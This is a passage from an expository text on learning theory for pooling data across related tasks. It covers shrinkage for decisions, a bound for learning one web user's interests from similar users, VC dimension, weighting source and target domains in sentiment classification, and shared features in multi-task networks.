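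To explain why pooling helps, they identify two parts of the leave-one-out cost that change with the amount of pooling. The first is how much worse a decision does on the task's own data than the SAA decision, which grows as the anchor gets more weight. The second, instability, is how much the cost of the decision on an observation rises when that observation is left out of the data. It is zero when the decision depends on the anchor alone. Pooling helps when the separate decisions are unstable, as they usually are with little data, and the anchor's decision is not too bad. This split resembles the one between bias and variance, but it applies to any cost function and divides the total differently even for squared error.

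Gupta and Kallus tested the method on daily sales from 1,115 shops of a European pharmacy chain. They treated each shop's sales as demand for a single product and set the best order at the 95th percentile of demand. In simulations with about ten days of data per shop, drawn from the shops' full records, Shrunken-SAA improved on separate estimation by as much as 10 to 15% when there were many shops, and it was already better with ten shops. Choosing α by the squared-error formula gave an improvement of 5 to 10%. A test on randomly chosen days from the actual records produced the same ranking. With more days per shop, all the methods approached the best possible cost and Shrunken-SAA's advantage shrank. Because the shops belong to one chain, the experiment shows the gain only for related tasks, and the evidence for unrelated tasks is theoretical.

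With many shops, the α chosen by Shrunken-SAA gave the average of all shops about three times the weight of a shop's own ten days of data, while the α from the squared-error formula led to almost no pooling. The shops' average daily sales ranged from 3,183 to 23,400, and a formula based on averages treats such shops as very different.

The value of pooling for a decision depends on how far apart the tasks' best decisions are, and these can agree even when the averages differ. In one of Gupta and Kallus's examples, with numbers filled in, demand is 100 units one day in ten and a smaller figure, which differs from task to task, on the other days. If the best order is the 95th percentile, it is 100 for every task. A task with ten observations has a 35% chance of containing no day with 100, in which case separate estimation orders too little. Suppose the anchor has a demand of 100 one day in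 ten and 1 on the other days. If the tasks' smaller figures are spread evenly up to 100, the squared-error formula gives this anchor the weight of only about a tenth of an observation, which is too little to change any order. Relying entirely on the anchor gives the right order for every task.

Pooling can also fail to help, which never happens with squared error and enough tasks. Suppose demand is either 0 or 1, the loss is the absolute error, and 1 is the more likely value in every task. The best decision is 1 for every task. If the anchor makes 0 more likely, adding its observations can only turn right decisions into wrong ones. Giving the anchor a small weight even raises the instability, because it moves the estimated probabilities closer to one half, where the decision flips. In Gupta and Kallus's simulation of this case, with about ten observations per task and an anchor that gave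 1 a probability of 0.3, leave-one-out validation chose α = 0, which is separate estimation. With the same data and an anchor probability of 0.75, it chose an α of about 16.

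## Learning one web user's interests from other users' data

The guarantees of James and Stein and of Gupta and Kallus concern the total or average error over many tasks, but the goal may be low error on one particular task. Crammer, Kearns and Wortman (2008) study this case in *Learning from Multiple Sources*. In their example, the learner must train a classifier for each user in a large population of web users to label sites as interesting or not, but it has only a few labels per user, from direct feedback or from clicks on search results. They analyse a form of partial pooling in which the learner merges a user's data with the data of the users whose interests are most similar, and runs ERM on the merged sample. If the merged sample covers k of the m users, including the user in question, then k = 1 gives the separate estimator and k = m gives the pooled one.

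The loss on a site is 0 if the classifier labels it correctly and 1 otherwise, so the expected loss is the classifier's error rate. The error rate of the classifier that ERM picks has no exact formula here, so Crammer and colleagues use a generalisation bound.

### Uniform convergence

If a classifier is fixed before the learner sees any data, its training error on n examples is an average of n independent zeros and ones, so it is probably close to the true error rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the two differ by more than t is at most 2exp(−2nt²). With 1,000 examples and t = 0.05, this bound is about 1.3%.

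ERM picks the classifier with the lowest training error in a class, and in a large class some bad classifiers will have low training error by luck. The harm is limited if all classifiers in the class simultaneously have training errors within t of their true errors, a property known as uniform convergence. Let ĥ be the classifier that ERM picks and h* the best one in the class. Then the true error of ĥ is at most its training error plus t. That training error is no higher than the training error of h*, which is at most the true error of h* plus t. The true error of ĥ is therefore at most 2t higher than that of h*.

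For a finite class H of |H| classifiers and n training examples, the probability that at least one classifier's training error differs from its true error by more than t is at most 2|H|exp(−2nt²), the sum of the bounds for the individual classifiers. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) show in *Understanding Machine Learning* that n ≥ ln(2|H|/δ)/(2t²) examples are therefore enough for uniform convergence within t with probability at least 1 − δ. The required sample grows only with the logarithm of |H|, so for t = 0.05 and 95% confidence it is 738 examples for one classifier, 2,120 for a thousand and 3,501 for a million.

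### VC dimension

Most useful classes are infinite. If a classifier marks a site as interesting when some score exceeds a threshold, the threshold can be any real number, and the formula above fails. But adding up the probabilities counts the same misleading samples many times. Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) point out in their lecture notes, *Measuring “richness” in H*, that two different classifiers can give the same label to every example in the sample and so have the same training error. It makes more sense to count the different ways the class can label the sample.

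Thresholds can label n points on a line in n + 1 ways, because all thresholds between two neighbouring points give the same labelling. Intervals, which mark everything between two cut-offs as interesting, can label them in n²/2 + n/2 + 1 ways. For 20 points, thresholds give 21 labellings and intervals give 211, out of 1,048,576 possible labellings.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class, written d, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1, because no threshold marks the lower of two points as interesting and the higher as not. For intervals it is 2, because any interval that contains the outer two of three points also contains the middle one. For straight lines that divide a plane it is 3, because lines can give three points all 8 labellings if the points form a triangle, but can give four points at most 14 of their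 16. In these examples d equals the number of parameters, but Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a class based on the sine function that has one parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

Once n exceeds d + 1, a class of VC dimension d can label n examples in at most (en/d)^d ways, where e is 2.718…, a result known as Sauer's lemma. With d = 10 and 100,000 examples, this is about 10⁴⁴ out of roughly 10³⁰¹⁰³ possible labellings. The natural logarithm of this bound is about 102, small enough for the argument for finite classes to work again. A class of infinite VC dimension has no such limit, and no algorithm can learn it. If the class can label 2n points in every way, the labels of n of them give no information about the rest. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that for any algorithm trained on n examples, there is then a distribution on which its error is at least 1/8 with probability at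 least 1/7, even though the class contains a perfect classifier.

Crammer and colleagues use a standard version of the finite-d result. With probability at least 1 − δ, the training error and true error of every classifier in the class differ by at most

β = √(8(d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ))/n).

By the argument above, the error of separate ERM is at most the lowest error in the class plus 2β. The lowest error in the class is the approximation error, which more data does not reduce. The complexity term, 2β, bounds the error from having a finite sample. It plays the role that variance played for averages, and it shrinks roughly as √(d/n).

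### A bound for the k nearest users

The theorem uses a measure of how much each user differs from the target user, user 1. Crammer and colleagues assume that all users' sites come from the same distribution and that each user labels sites by a fixed rule of their own, which may lie outside the class. The disparity εᵢ is an upper bound on the share of sites that user i and user 1 label differently. User 1's disparity is 0, and the other users are numbered in order of increasing disparity.

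Let nᵢ be the number of examples from user i, Nₖ = n₁ + … + nₖ the size of the merged sample, and ε̄ₖ the average disparity of the k nearest users, weighted by their numbers of examples. Every example counts equally in the merged sample; the next section considers weighting two sources unequally. With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier that ERM fits to the merged sample has, for every k from 1 to m at once, an error on user 1 of at most

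(lowest error in the class for user 1) + 2ε̄ₖ + Cₖ, where Cₖ = √(32(d ln(2eNₖ/d) + ln(8m/δ))/Nₖ).

The approximation error is the same for every k. As k grows, the disparity term rises because the learner includes more distant users, while the complexity term falls because the sample is larger. At k = 1 the disparity term is zero, and the bound matches the one for separate ERM except for a slightly larger logarithm, which is needed for the guarantee to hold at every k.

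The proof starts from a simple observation. If a classifier h labels a site differently from user 1, then either h also differs from user i on that site or user i differs from user 1. Write errᵢ(h) for the error of h on user i. Then

err₁(h) ≤ errᵢ(h) + εᵢ,

and, by the same reasoning with the users exchanged, errᵢ(h) ≤ err₁(h) + εᵢ. These are triangle inequalities, like the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The rest takes four steps, in which h* is the best classifier for user 1 and ĥ is the one that ERM fits to the merged sample.

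1. Average the first inequality over the k users, weighted by their examples. The error of ĥ on user 1 is at most its expected error on the merged data plus ε̄ₖ.
2. By uniform convergence, the expected error of ĥ on the merged data is at most its training error plus β, now computed for Nₖ examples. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't require the examples to come from the same user, only to be independent.
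3. ERM chose ĥ, so its training error is no higher than that of h*, which is at most the expected error of h* on the merged data plus β.
4. Average the second inequality in the same way. The expected error of h* on the merged data is at most its error on user 1 plus ε̄ₖ.

Adding these up gives the error of h* on user 1 plus 2ε̄ₖ + 2β. To make the result hold for all k at once, Crammer and colleagues split the allowed failure probability δ among the m possible values of k, which is why m appears in the logarithm.

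The disparity counts twice because the argument goes from user 1 to the merged data and back, and the error on user 1 can in fact be almost twice the disparity. Suppose the class has only two classifiers, which disagree on 10% of sites. User 1 always agrees with the first. User 2 agrees with the first on slightly less than half of those sites and with the second on the rest, and both classifiers match user 2 everywhere else. The disparity is then just over 5%. If nearly all the data come from user 2, ERM picks the second classifier, whose error on user 1 is 10%, almost twice the disparity.

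For regression with squared loss, the triangle inequality holds only with an extra factor of 2, so the bound includes four times the approximation error and six times the average disparity. The factor of four makes the bound a poor guide when no model in the class fits well, because the bound stays above the lowest error in the class even with k = 1 and unlimited data.

### How many users to include

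Since the bound holds for every k, the learner can pick the k with the smallest 2ε̄ₖ + Cₖ. This requires only the disparities, the sample sizes and d, so the learner can choose the group before collecting any training labels. Crammer and colleagues note that the rule never skips a near user in favour of a more distant one, which is the right policy for bounds based on the VC dimension.

The rule can be simplified by asking when one more user is worth adding. Suppose this user's data are a small fraction q of the merged sample. Including them raises the disparity term by about 2q(εₖ₊₁ − ε̄ₖ). The complexity term falls roughly as one over the square root of the sample size, so it drops by about qCₖ/2. Adding the user therefore lowers the bound when

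εₖ₊₁ < ε̄ₖ + Cₖ/4, approximately.

At k = 1 the average disparity is zero, so the nearest other user helps only if their disparity is less than about a quarter of user 1's own complexity term. This term goes to zero as user 1 gathers more data, so eventually no user with a positive disparity helps, and k falls to 1.

With ten users, a class with VC dimension 10, 95% confidence and 100,000 examples per user, the complexity term is 0.193 using only user 1's data and 0.067 using all ten users' data. Pooling all ten therefore gives a smaller bound when 2ε̄ is below 0.126, so when the average disparity ε̄ is below about 0.063. This average includes user 1's own data, which has zero disparity, so the other nine may each differ from user 1 on up to 7% of sites.

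Intermediate values of k matter when some users differ from user 1 more than others do. In the table, the nearest other user disagrees with user 1 on 2% of sites, the next on 4%, and so on up to 18%. The figures leave out the approximation error.

| Examples per user | Bound for k = 1 (separate) | Best k | Bound at best k | Bound for k = 10 (pooled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.547 | 6 | 0.344 | 0.373 |
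| 100,000 | 0.193 | 3 | 0.157 | 0.247 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.067 | 1 | 0.067 | 0.203 |

The bound for pooling all ten is lower than the bound for separate fitting in the first row and higher in the other two, as with the averages in the first section. The best group's bound is lower than both in the first two rows.

With 1,000 examples per user, the complexity term for one user is 1.50. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning it gives no information. Pooling all ten users' data lowers the term to 0.55, which is still worse than the 0.5 error rate of a coin toss. A single user needs about 2,550 examples to bring the term below 1 and about 12,200 to bring it below 0.5, and few people label that many websites.

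### Does the rule pick good groups?

Crammer and colleagues illustrate the rule with 100 classifiers. Each input is a number between 0 and 1 and a fair coin flip, and each classifier has two thresholds, one for heads and one for tails. A classifier is therefore a point in a unit square, and the share of inputs on which two classifiers disagree is proportional to the horizontal plus the vertical distance between their points. The 100 points are placed at random in the square, and classifiers have less data the farther their points are from (0.75, 0.75).

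They then drew a line between two classifiers whenever the rule used the data of one to learn the other. The lines are few and short near (0.75, 0.75), where the classifiers have enough data of their own, and long and numerous far from it. Classifiers with many close neighbours also rely less on distant ones. The groups differ from one classifier to the next, which a single amount of shrinkage for all tasks does not allow. However, the largest samples in this illustration have about 140 examples, for which the theorem's complexity term is more than 2 at 95% confidence, so the learner is ranking the options by vacuous bounds.

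A second simulation tested the ranking on 30 linear classifiers in 15 dimensions, which were noisy copies of three originals and had only 8 training examples each on average. For each target, Crammer and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the nearest k samples for each k and measured its error on 500 test examples. Adding the first few samples tended to reduce the error, and adding samples from quite different classifiers tended to increase it. The bound followed a similar curve, and the k at its lowest point was usually a good choice.

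Crammer and colleagues replaced the theorem's factor of √32, about 5.7, with 1/4, 1/2 or 1/√2, and left the factor of 2 on the disparity unchanged. With the original factor, the complexity term is above 10 for 8 examples and the 99.9% confidence they chose. The replacement affects the choice of k as well as the height of the curve, because a smaller complexity term makes the rule stop earlier. A learner who uses the rule this way has to choose the constant without help from the theorem, perhaps by validation. The simulation also used the true disparities, which are easy to calculate for linear classifiers with known weights.

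### Estimating the disparities

In practice the learner has to estimate how much users differ. If two users have labelled the same sites, the share of sites on which their labels disagree estimates their disparity, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error. Crammer and colleagues show that (2 ln m + ln(2/δ))/(2t²) common sites per pair are enough to estimate all disparities among m users to within t, with probability at least 1 − δ. For t = 0.05 and 95% confidence, that is 1,659 sites for ten users and 6,264 for a million.

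The number of labels needed to compare two users doesn't depend on d, so for a rich class it is far smaller than the number needed to learn a good classifier for either. Crammer and colleagues suggest film ratings as a suitable case, since pairs of users have often seen many of the same films. Comparing labels on common examples also gives the learner direct evidence about whether one task resembles another, which the radon data in the first section did not provide.

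Users with few labels most need other people's data, but they will have few labeled examples in common with anyone. If the 30 classifiers in the simulation had 8 common examples per pair, the margin of error t at 95% confidence would be 0.81, which is too large to be useful. The margin weakens the bound even when there is more data, because the learner has to add t to every estimated disparity to be safe. In the worked example with 100,000 examples per user, pooling helps only when the average disparity is below 0.063, and a margin of 0.05 would use up most of that allowance. Reducing the margin to 0.01 takes about 41,500 common sites per pair.

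Even, Massoulié and Scaman (2022), in *Sample Optimality and All-for-all Strategies in Personalized Federated and Collaborative Learning*, also assume that the differences between users are known for a later rule of this kind, which they support with lower bounds. Philippenko, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive collaboration for online personalized distributed learning with heterogeneous clients*, remove this assumption by comparing the gradients of the users' losses at each training step. A gradient describes how a loss would change with the model's parameters. Another user's data are used only if that user's gradient differs from the target user's by less than the size of the target user's gradient. The target user's gradient shrinks as the model improves, so the group of useful collaborators shrinks too. When users differ moderately, the group goes from everyone to a few similar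 users and then to the target user alone.

### The assumption of identical sites

The theorem for classifiers assumes that all users' sites come from one distribution, but real users visit different sites. Suppose user 2 would label every site as user 1 does but visits only news sites, while user 1 mostly reads about cooking. Their disparity is zero, yet user 2's labels give little information about cooking sites, and a classifier that fits those labels well may be wrong on most of what user 1 reads. The first step of the proof fails because the two users' errors are then averages over different sites. The rule could still recommend using a large share of user 2's data.

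### How loose the bounds are

The VC bound holds even for the worst distribution and the worst classifier in the class, so it is usually far above the actual error. Crammer and colleagues mention that they could instead use complexity measures that depend on the observed data, which can be more accurate. But the learner may then have to run the learning algorithm for every k to find the best one.

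The problem is worse for large neural networks. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) is one of many papers to report that classical bounds for such models are mostly vacuous. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) cites Nagarajan and Kolter's 2019 proof that any uniform bound over a class fixed before seeing the data must be vacuous in deep learning, because the class includes networks that have memorised random noise.

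Bounds that depend on the learned model can do better. In *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Zakerinia, Ghobadi and Lampert (2025) show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between average training error and average true error is at most √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2N)), where b is the number of bits needed to describe all the learned models and N is the total number of examples. One of their experiments had 30 image-recognition tasks with 2,000 examples each and a network with 21,840 weights. A separate model trained in a random subspace needed 400 adjustable numbers to reach 90% of the usual accuracy. When the models were trained in a shared, learned subspace, 950 numbers were enough for all 30, about 32 per task. At 32 bits per number, the formula gives a gap of up to 1.49 for a separate model and 0.42 for the models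 that share a subspace. As with the web users, combining the tasks' data can make a vacuous bound informative. Zakerinia and colleagues compress the numbers further and obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for deep multi-task networks.

### Comparing two upper bounds

A smaller upper bound on the error does not guarantee a smaller error, even when the disparities are known exactly and every assumption holds. In the example of ten users with 100,000 examples each, suppose that one classifier in the class matches user 1 perfectly and another, which differs from it on 5.5% of sites, matches the other nine users. The average disparity is just under 0.05, so the bound is 0.166 for pooling and 0.193 for separate fitting, and the rule merges all ten users. ERM on the merged data follows the majority and mislabels about 5.5% of sites for user 1.

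The separate classifier's error is much lower than its bound. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that if the class contains a perfect classifier, the error of ERM shrinks roughly as d/n instead of √(d/n). Here d/n is 0.0001. Constants and a logarithmic factor raise the guaranteed error above that, but it stays well below 1%. Pooling therefore gives user 1 many times the error of separate training, even though the pooled classifier has the lower bound. The rule overestimated the error caused by the finite sample, and so it allowed too much bias.

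Proving that pooling helps requires an upper bound on its error that lies below a lower bound on the error of separate learning. Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015) make this kind of comparison for linear classifiers without label noise in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*. Their upper bound is for tasks that learn a common representation of the inputs. Their lower bound is for learning each task alone, using algorithms whose results don't depend on how the input space is rotated. From these bounds they work out how many tasks and examples are needed, for data of a given dimension, before learning together is worthwhile.

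## Weighting two data sources in sentiment classification

The bound for web users assumes that everyone visits the same kinds of sites, and it gives every example in the merged sample the same weight. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) drop both restrictions for two data sets. In one of their examples, an email provider has a large labelled collection of messages from its current users and wants a spam filter for a new user, who has marked only a few messages. The new user's messages are the target domain, and the large collection is the source domain. As with the web users, only the error on the target matters.

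### One weight for three estimators

Suppose the learner has nₜ labelled target examples and nₛ labelled source examples, N in total. Weighted ERM picks the classifier with the lowest value of

w · (error rate on the target sample) + (1 − w) · (error rate on the source sample),

where w is a number between 0 and 1. Each target example then has weight w/nₜ and each source example (1 − w)/nₛ.

Setting w = 1 gives the separate estimator, and w = 0 gives a classifier trained only on source data. Setting w = nₜ/N weights all examples equally, which gives the pooled estimator. With 1,000 target and 2,500 source examples, this value is about 0.29. At w = 0.5, one target example counts as much as 2.5 source examples.

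### Measuring the difference between domains

A classifier may do well on the source and badly on the target because the target has more of the examples it gets wrong. The largest difference in probability between the two domains, over all sets of examples, is a poor measure of this risk because a learner can't estimate it reliably from finite samples and because it takes into account sets that no classifier in the class could pick out.

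Ben-David and colleagues therefore consider only the sets on which two classifiers from the class disagree. For each pair of classifiers, take the share of target examples on which they disagree and the share of source examples on which they disagree. The divergence Δ is the largest difference between these shares over all pairs. (The original definition is twice as large. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, a set of slides on transfer learning, leave out the factor of 2, and so does this section.)

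Δ doesn't depend on labels, so the learner can estimate it from unlabelled examples. The learner marks every source example 0 and every target example 1, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier is wrong on a share e of each sample, it classifies as source a share 1 − e of the source examples and a share e of the target examples. The difference between these shares, 1 − 2e, is the estimate of Δ. A classifier that is wrong on 10% of the examples gives an estimate of 0.8, and one that does no better than chance gives 0.

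This estimate tends to be too low for two reasons. It covers only sets that a single classifier marks, while Δ also covers sets on which two classifiers disagree. Finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is also computationally intractable, so in practice the learner uses one that may not be the best. A valid bound needs an estimate at least as large as Δ.

### The error of the best joint classifier

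The divergence does not use the labels, which may depend on the inputs differently in the two domains. Ben-David and colleagues account for this with the joint error λ, the lowest sum of source and target error that a single classifier in the class can reach.

Let h* be the classifier that reaches it, and h any other. The error of h on the target is at most its disagreement with h* there plus the target error of h*. The disagreement on the target is at most Δ larger than on the source, where it is at most the source error of h plus that of h*. Adding these up gives

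target error of h ≤ source error of h + Δ + λ.

If λ is large, no classifier in the class does well in both domains, so one that fits the source well will do badly on the target. Suppose the domains have the same examples but opposite labels. The two errors of any classifier then sum to 1, so λ = 1 and the inequality gives no information. A learner who knew to reverse the labels could still use the source data. Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, study such a case for support vector machines. If the target sample is at most half as large as the source sample, the worst-case error with non-negative weights is exponentially larger than that of the best unrestricted method, even if the learner knows that the labels are reversed.

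Unlabelled data aren't enough to estimate λ. In an example from Feng and Tian's slides, source examples sit at the odd positions on a line, target examples sit at the even ones, and the hypotheses are thresholds. All source labels are 0. The target labels are either all 0 or all 1, and a threshold can fit them perfectly in both cases. Because the positions alternate, Δ is close to zero. But if the target labels are all 1, no threshold fits both domains and λ is close to 1. Without target labels, no algorithm can tell the two cases apart. Ben-David and colleagues point out that a learner with enough labelled target data to estimate λ accurately wouldn't need the source.

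### The bound and its best weight

By the inequality above, and the same one with the domains exchanged, the weighted error of any classifier differs from its target error by at most (1 − w)(Δ + λ). The rest of the proof follows the steps of the proof for web users. With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier that weighted ERM picks has a target error of at most

(lowest target error in the class) + 4K√(w²/nₜ + (1 − w)²/nₛ) + 2(1 − w)(Δ + λ),

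where K = √(2d ln(2(N + 1)) + 2 ln(8/δ)) and d is the VC dimension, as before.

The middle term acts as the variance. One divided by the sum under the root is an effective sample size. It equals nₜ for the separate estimator and reaches its maximum, N, under plain pooling. The last term is the bias, which is proportional to the weight on the source.

To find the best weight, Ben-David and colleagues drop the constants and logarithms. With A = Δ + λ, what remains to minimise is

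√(d(w²/nₜ + (1 − w)²/nₛ)) + (1 − w)A.

Start from the separate estimator and move a small weight q to the source. The variance term, which was √(d/nₜ), falls by about q√(d/nₜ), and the bias term rises by qA. The move therefore lowers the total only if A < √(d/nₜ), that is, if

nₜ < d/A².

The total is a convex function of w, so if a small move doesn't help, a larger one doesn't either. The size of the source sample does not appear in the condition. Once there are d/A² target examples, the learner who minimises this expression ignores the source data, however plentiful they are. Below that number, the best weight is

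w = (nₜ/N)(1 + nₛ/√(dN/A² − nₜnₛ)).

If A = 0, this is plain pooling. When nₜ is below d/A², the best w approaches 1 as the source sample shrinks, but reaches 1 only when there are no source data. Ben-David and colleagues' formula therefore doesn't support the second threshold they describe, below which a small source sample should be ignored.

Ben-David and colleagues chose d = 1,601 and A = 0.715 to match their reviews of clothing (the target) and DVDs (the source). With these values, the threshold is about 3,130 clothing reviews. The table gives the simplified expression for 2,500 DVD reviews.

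| Target reviews | Best w | Separate | Source only | Pooled | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.17 | 2.53 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 1.38 |
| 500 | 0.31 | 1.79 | 1.52 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 1.27 | 1.52 | 1.19 | 1.10 |
| 2,000 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.52 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 0.63 | 1.52 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

Most of these figures are above 1, so they are useful only for ranking the options. The best weight gives a value at most 7% lower than the better of separate and pooled estimation. This small gain supports a simpler rule from Feng and Tian's slides. The rule estimates Δ and λ from the training data, pools if Δ + λ is below a constant times √(d/nₜ), and otherwise uses the target data alone. It never does much worse than separate estimation, but the slides don't give a value for the constant.

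With the theorem's own constants, 95% confidence and 2,500 source reviews, the threshold would be roughly 340,000 target reviews. Dropping the constants lowers it to 3,130.

### The product reviews

The experiments first appeared in 2007 in *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, where Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues published an earlier version of the theory. They used Amazon reviews, counting four or five stars as positive and one or two as negative. The inputs to their linear classifiers were counts of the 1,600 most frequent words and word pairs. Vocabulary varies between products, since a negative book review might criticize the plot, while a negative review of a kitchen product might mention a lid that won't close. But a classifier that gives positive weight to all positive words should work for every product, so the researchers assumed that λ was negligible.

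Clothing was the target in every experiment. Its estimated distance from the source was 0.336 for kitchen goods, 0.447 for electronics, 0.715 for DVDs and 0.78 for books. Substituting these distances for A gives a threshold of about 14,200 clothing reviews when the source is kitchen goods and 2,630 when it is books.

Blitzer and colleagues trained classifiers at many values of w and compared the test error with the simplified expression. They varied one quantity at a time:

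- With 1,000 clothing reviews and 2,500 source reviews, the more distant sources led to higher test error. The formula puts the best w at 0.39 for kitchen goods, 0.43 for electronics, 0.53 for DVDs and 0.56 for books.
- With 2,500 DVD reviews and between 250 and 2,000 clothing reviews, more clothing reviews lowered the error and raised the best w.
- With 2,500 clothing reviews and between 250 and 2,500 DVD reviews, they concluded that it was best to use only the clothing reviews.

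The test error curves were roughly convex in w, like the expression, and the w that minimised the expression also gave a low test error in each case. Blitzer and colleagues used the same complexity constant for every curve to avoid fitting the prediction to the results. The evidence is still limited, because they reported the results as curves without stating how far the predicted weights were from the best ones, and all the results concern one target. The last experiment also came close to the predicted cut-off without crossing it, since its 2,500 clothing reviews were below the threshold of 3,130 and the formula gives a best w of 0.91 with 2,500 DVD reviews.

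### How tight the divergence bounds are

Later researchers mostly found such bounds too loose to serve as guarantees. In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) listed 25 bounds for learners without target labels and found that none had been computed in full in the paper that introduced it. They computed four for neural networks that classified images of digits and X-rays, and all four were vacuous. Some became informative when they trained the network briefly on part of the data and measured its complexity by how far the weights moved afterwards. Even this required assuming that both domains share a labelling rule and that the source covers every kind of target example.

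The divergence is the largest difference over all pairs of classifiers, which nobody can compute for neural networks. Approximations give values that are too low, as in the review experiments. According to *ODD* (2025), this is why bounds based on the divergence rarely predict target performance. *Recovery Guarantees for Continual Learning of Dependent Tasks* (2026) points out that for regression losses, a divergence of this kind can grow without limit as the two domains become more different.

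The bound can also be pessimistic when the source is ideal. In another example from Feng and Tian's slides, target examples are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and source examples between 0 and 2. In both domains, the correct label depends on whether an example is below 0.5. Any threshold's target error is at most twice its source error, so a million source examples would locate the right threshold to within a few millionths. But the divergence is 0.5 and d is 1, so by the simplified rule the learner should discard the source data after four target examples. With the theorem's full constants, the cut-off is about 630.

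The bound is still used. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, presents it as the cleanest mathematical introduction to the subject. The book also describes networks that learn features from which a classifier can't tell the domains apart, and notes that making the inputs look alike doesn't supply missing labels. *Euclid's Gift* (2025) uses the bound to justify training vision-language models on geometry problems as a substitute for spatial tasks, but drops λ. The example with odd and even positions shows why dropping it needs a separate argument. *Domain-Adapted Diffusion Models for Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) is closer to the bound's original purpose. Its weights for several sources have no closed formula, so the method chooses them by minimising a risk bound.

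### What source data are worth

The cut-off at d/A² comes from the form of the bound. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, consider the bounds too imprecise to show the full benefit of weighting, and calculate the exact error for a simpler problem. The target is a list of d averages, the source's true averages lie at distance D from it, and each observation has noise variance 1 in every coordinate. The expected squared error of the weighted estimate is

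(1 − w)²D² + d(w²/nₜ + (1 − w)²/nₛ).

At the best w, this can be written as

d/(nₜ + 1/(1/nₛ + D²/d)).

The source sample therefore reduces error as much as 1/(1/nₛ + D²/d) extra target examples would. This number is always positive, so the best weight on the source is too. It never exceeds d/D², the counterpart of the threshold in the bound. When nₜ reaches d/D², unlimited source data would still halve the error, because moving a small weight q to the source adds a squared bias of only q²D² to the squared error, while the variance falls in proportion to q. In the bound, the bias term also rises in proportion to q and can cancel the whole gain.

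Chen and Feng found the same pattern in classification. In their model, the class boundary is linear in both domains, but the source's boundary is tilted from the target's by an amount τ. Up to constant factors, the lowest worst-case excess risk any method can reach is 1/(nₜ + s²/(1/nₛ + τ²)), where s is the strength of the source's signal in the target's direction. With s = 1 and τ = 0.1, 100 source examples are worth 50 target examples, and 10,000 are worth 99. No number of source examples is worth more than 100 target examples, because the direction of the tilt is unknown even when the source's boundary is known exactly.

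The learner doesn't know D or τ and has to choose the weight from data. Chen and Feng's method fits a classifier to both samples and checks its decisions against separate target data. If the check fails, the method uses a classifier trained on the target alone. For any source, the method's excess risk stays within a logarithmic factor of the separate estimator's rate. Chen and Feng don't provide an efficient algorithm for the check, and they use ordinary validation on target data in their simulations.

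Validation also worked for Jain and colleagues, who classified sentiment with film reviews from IMDB as the target and reviews from Rotten Tomatoes or Goodreads as the source. With a well-chosen weight, the combined data gave a lower test error than either data set alone and than plain pooling, which sometimes got worse as they added source reviews. But they set aside 10,000 IMDB reviews for validation, which a learner with only a few hundred target reviews can't do. Instead of validation, they propose a formula that predicts the error at every weight from models trained on each data set alone. It matched the measured error curves well in most of their experiments.

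## Regression tasks that share features

In the last section, one weight controlled how much the whole model relied on the source data. A learner can also split the model into a part that all tasks share and a separate part for each task. In a neural network, the early layers turn an input into a short list of numbers, called features, and the output layer combines the features into a prediction. In hard parameter sharing, all tasks use the same early layers, but each task has its own output layer. For example, the users of a mail provider could share the features that describe a message, while each user has separate weights for deciding what counts as spam.

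### What sharing saves

Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, worked out how many examples this design requires. One of his examples is handwriting. Each task is to tell one character from all the others, and a step that undoes small rotations and shifts would help with every character. Let the shared layers have W adjustable weights and produce k features. Baxter proves that, for a fixed accuracy and confidence, it is enough for each task to have a number of examples proportional to

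k + W/m.

He also writes this as a + b/m, where a is the number of examples a task needs if the right features are already known and b measures the complexity of the shared part.

The proof again uses uniform convergence, but over sets of m models that share features. Each set has W shared weights and k + 1 output weights per task, for a total of W + m(k + 1). The logarithm of the effective number of sets grows in proportion to this total, so the total number of examples, mn, must as well. Dividing by m gives the formula for n.

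At one extreme, separate estimation shares nothing across tasks, so W is zero and data from other tasks don't help. At the other, pooled estimation fixes the output weights in advance, so no task has its own part, all tasks use the same model, and together they must supply about W examples. With W = 10,000 and k = 10, the formula gives 10,010 examples for a single task, 110 per task for 100 tasks and 20 per task for 1,000 tasks, and it never falls below 10 per task.

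Baxter also proves a lower bound for networks with binary features and outputs. With fewer examples per task than a constant times k + W/m, any algorithm fails on some set of tasks. The formula is therefore correct up to constants and logarithms, but the constants are so large that only the ratios between the resulting sample sizes are useful. For example, a network with 100 inputs, 20 hidden units and 10 features has W = 2,230. To keep its average true error within 0.1 of its average training error with 95% confidence, the upper bound gives about 47 million examples per task with 100 tasks, and 3.1 billion with one task.

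The theorem relates the training loss to the expected loss, but both can still be large. If no single set of features suits all the tasks, even the best shared set leaves an error that more tasks and more data don't remove, and this error is the method's bias. Baxter states that there is no hope of a small error if the network cannot represent good common features.

Later bounds write the assumption into the model. Watkins, Ullah and colleagues, in *Optimistic Rates for Multi-Task Representation Learning*, suppose that a common set of features exists, that each task's outcomes depend on the inputs only through those features, and that all tasks have the same distribution of inputs. Their bound depends on

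c = (complexity of the features + m · complexity of one output layer)/(mn),

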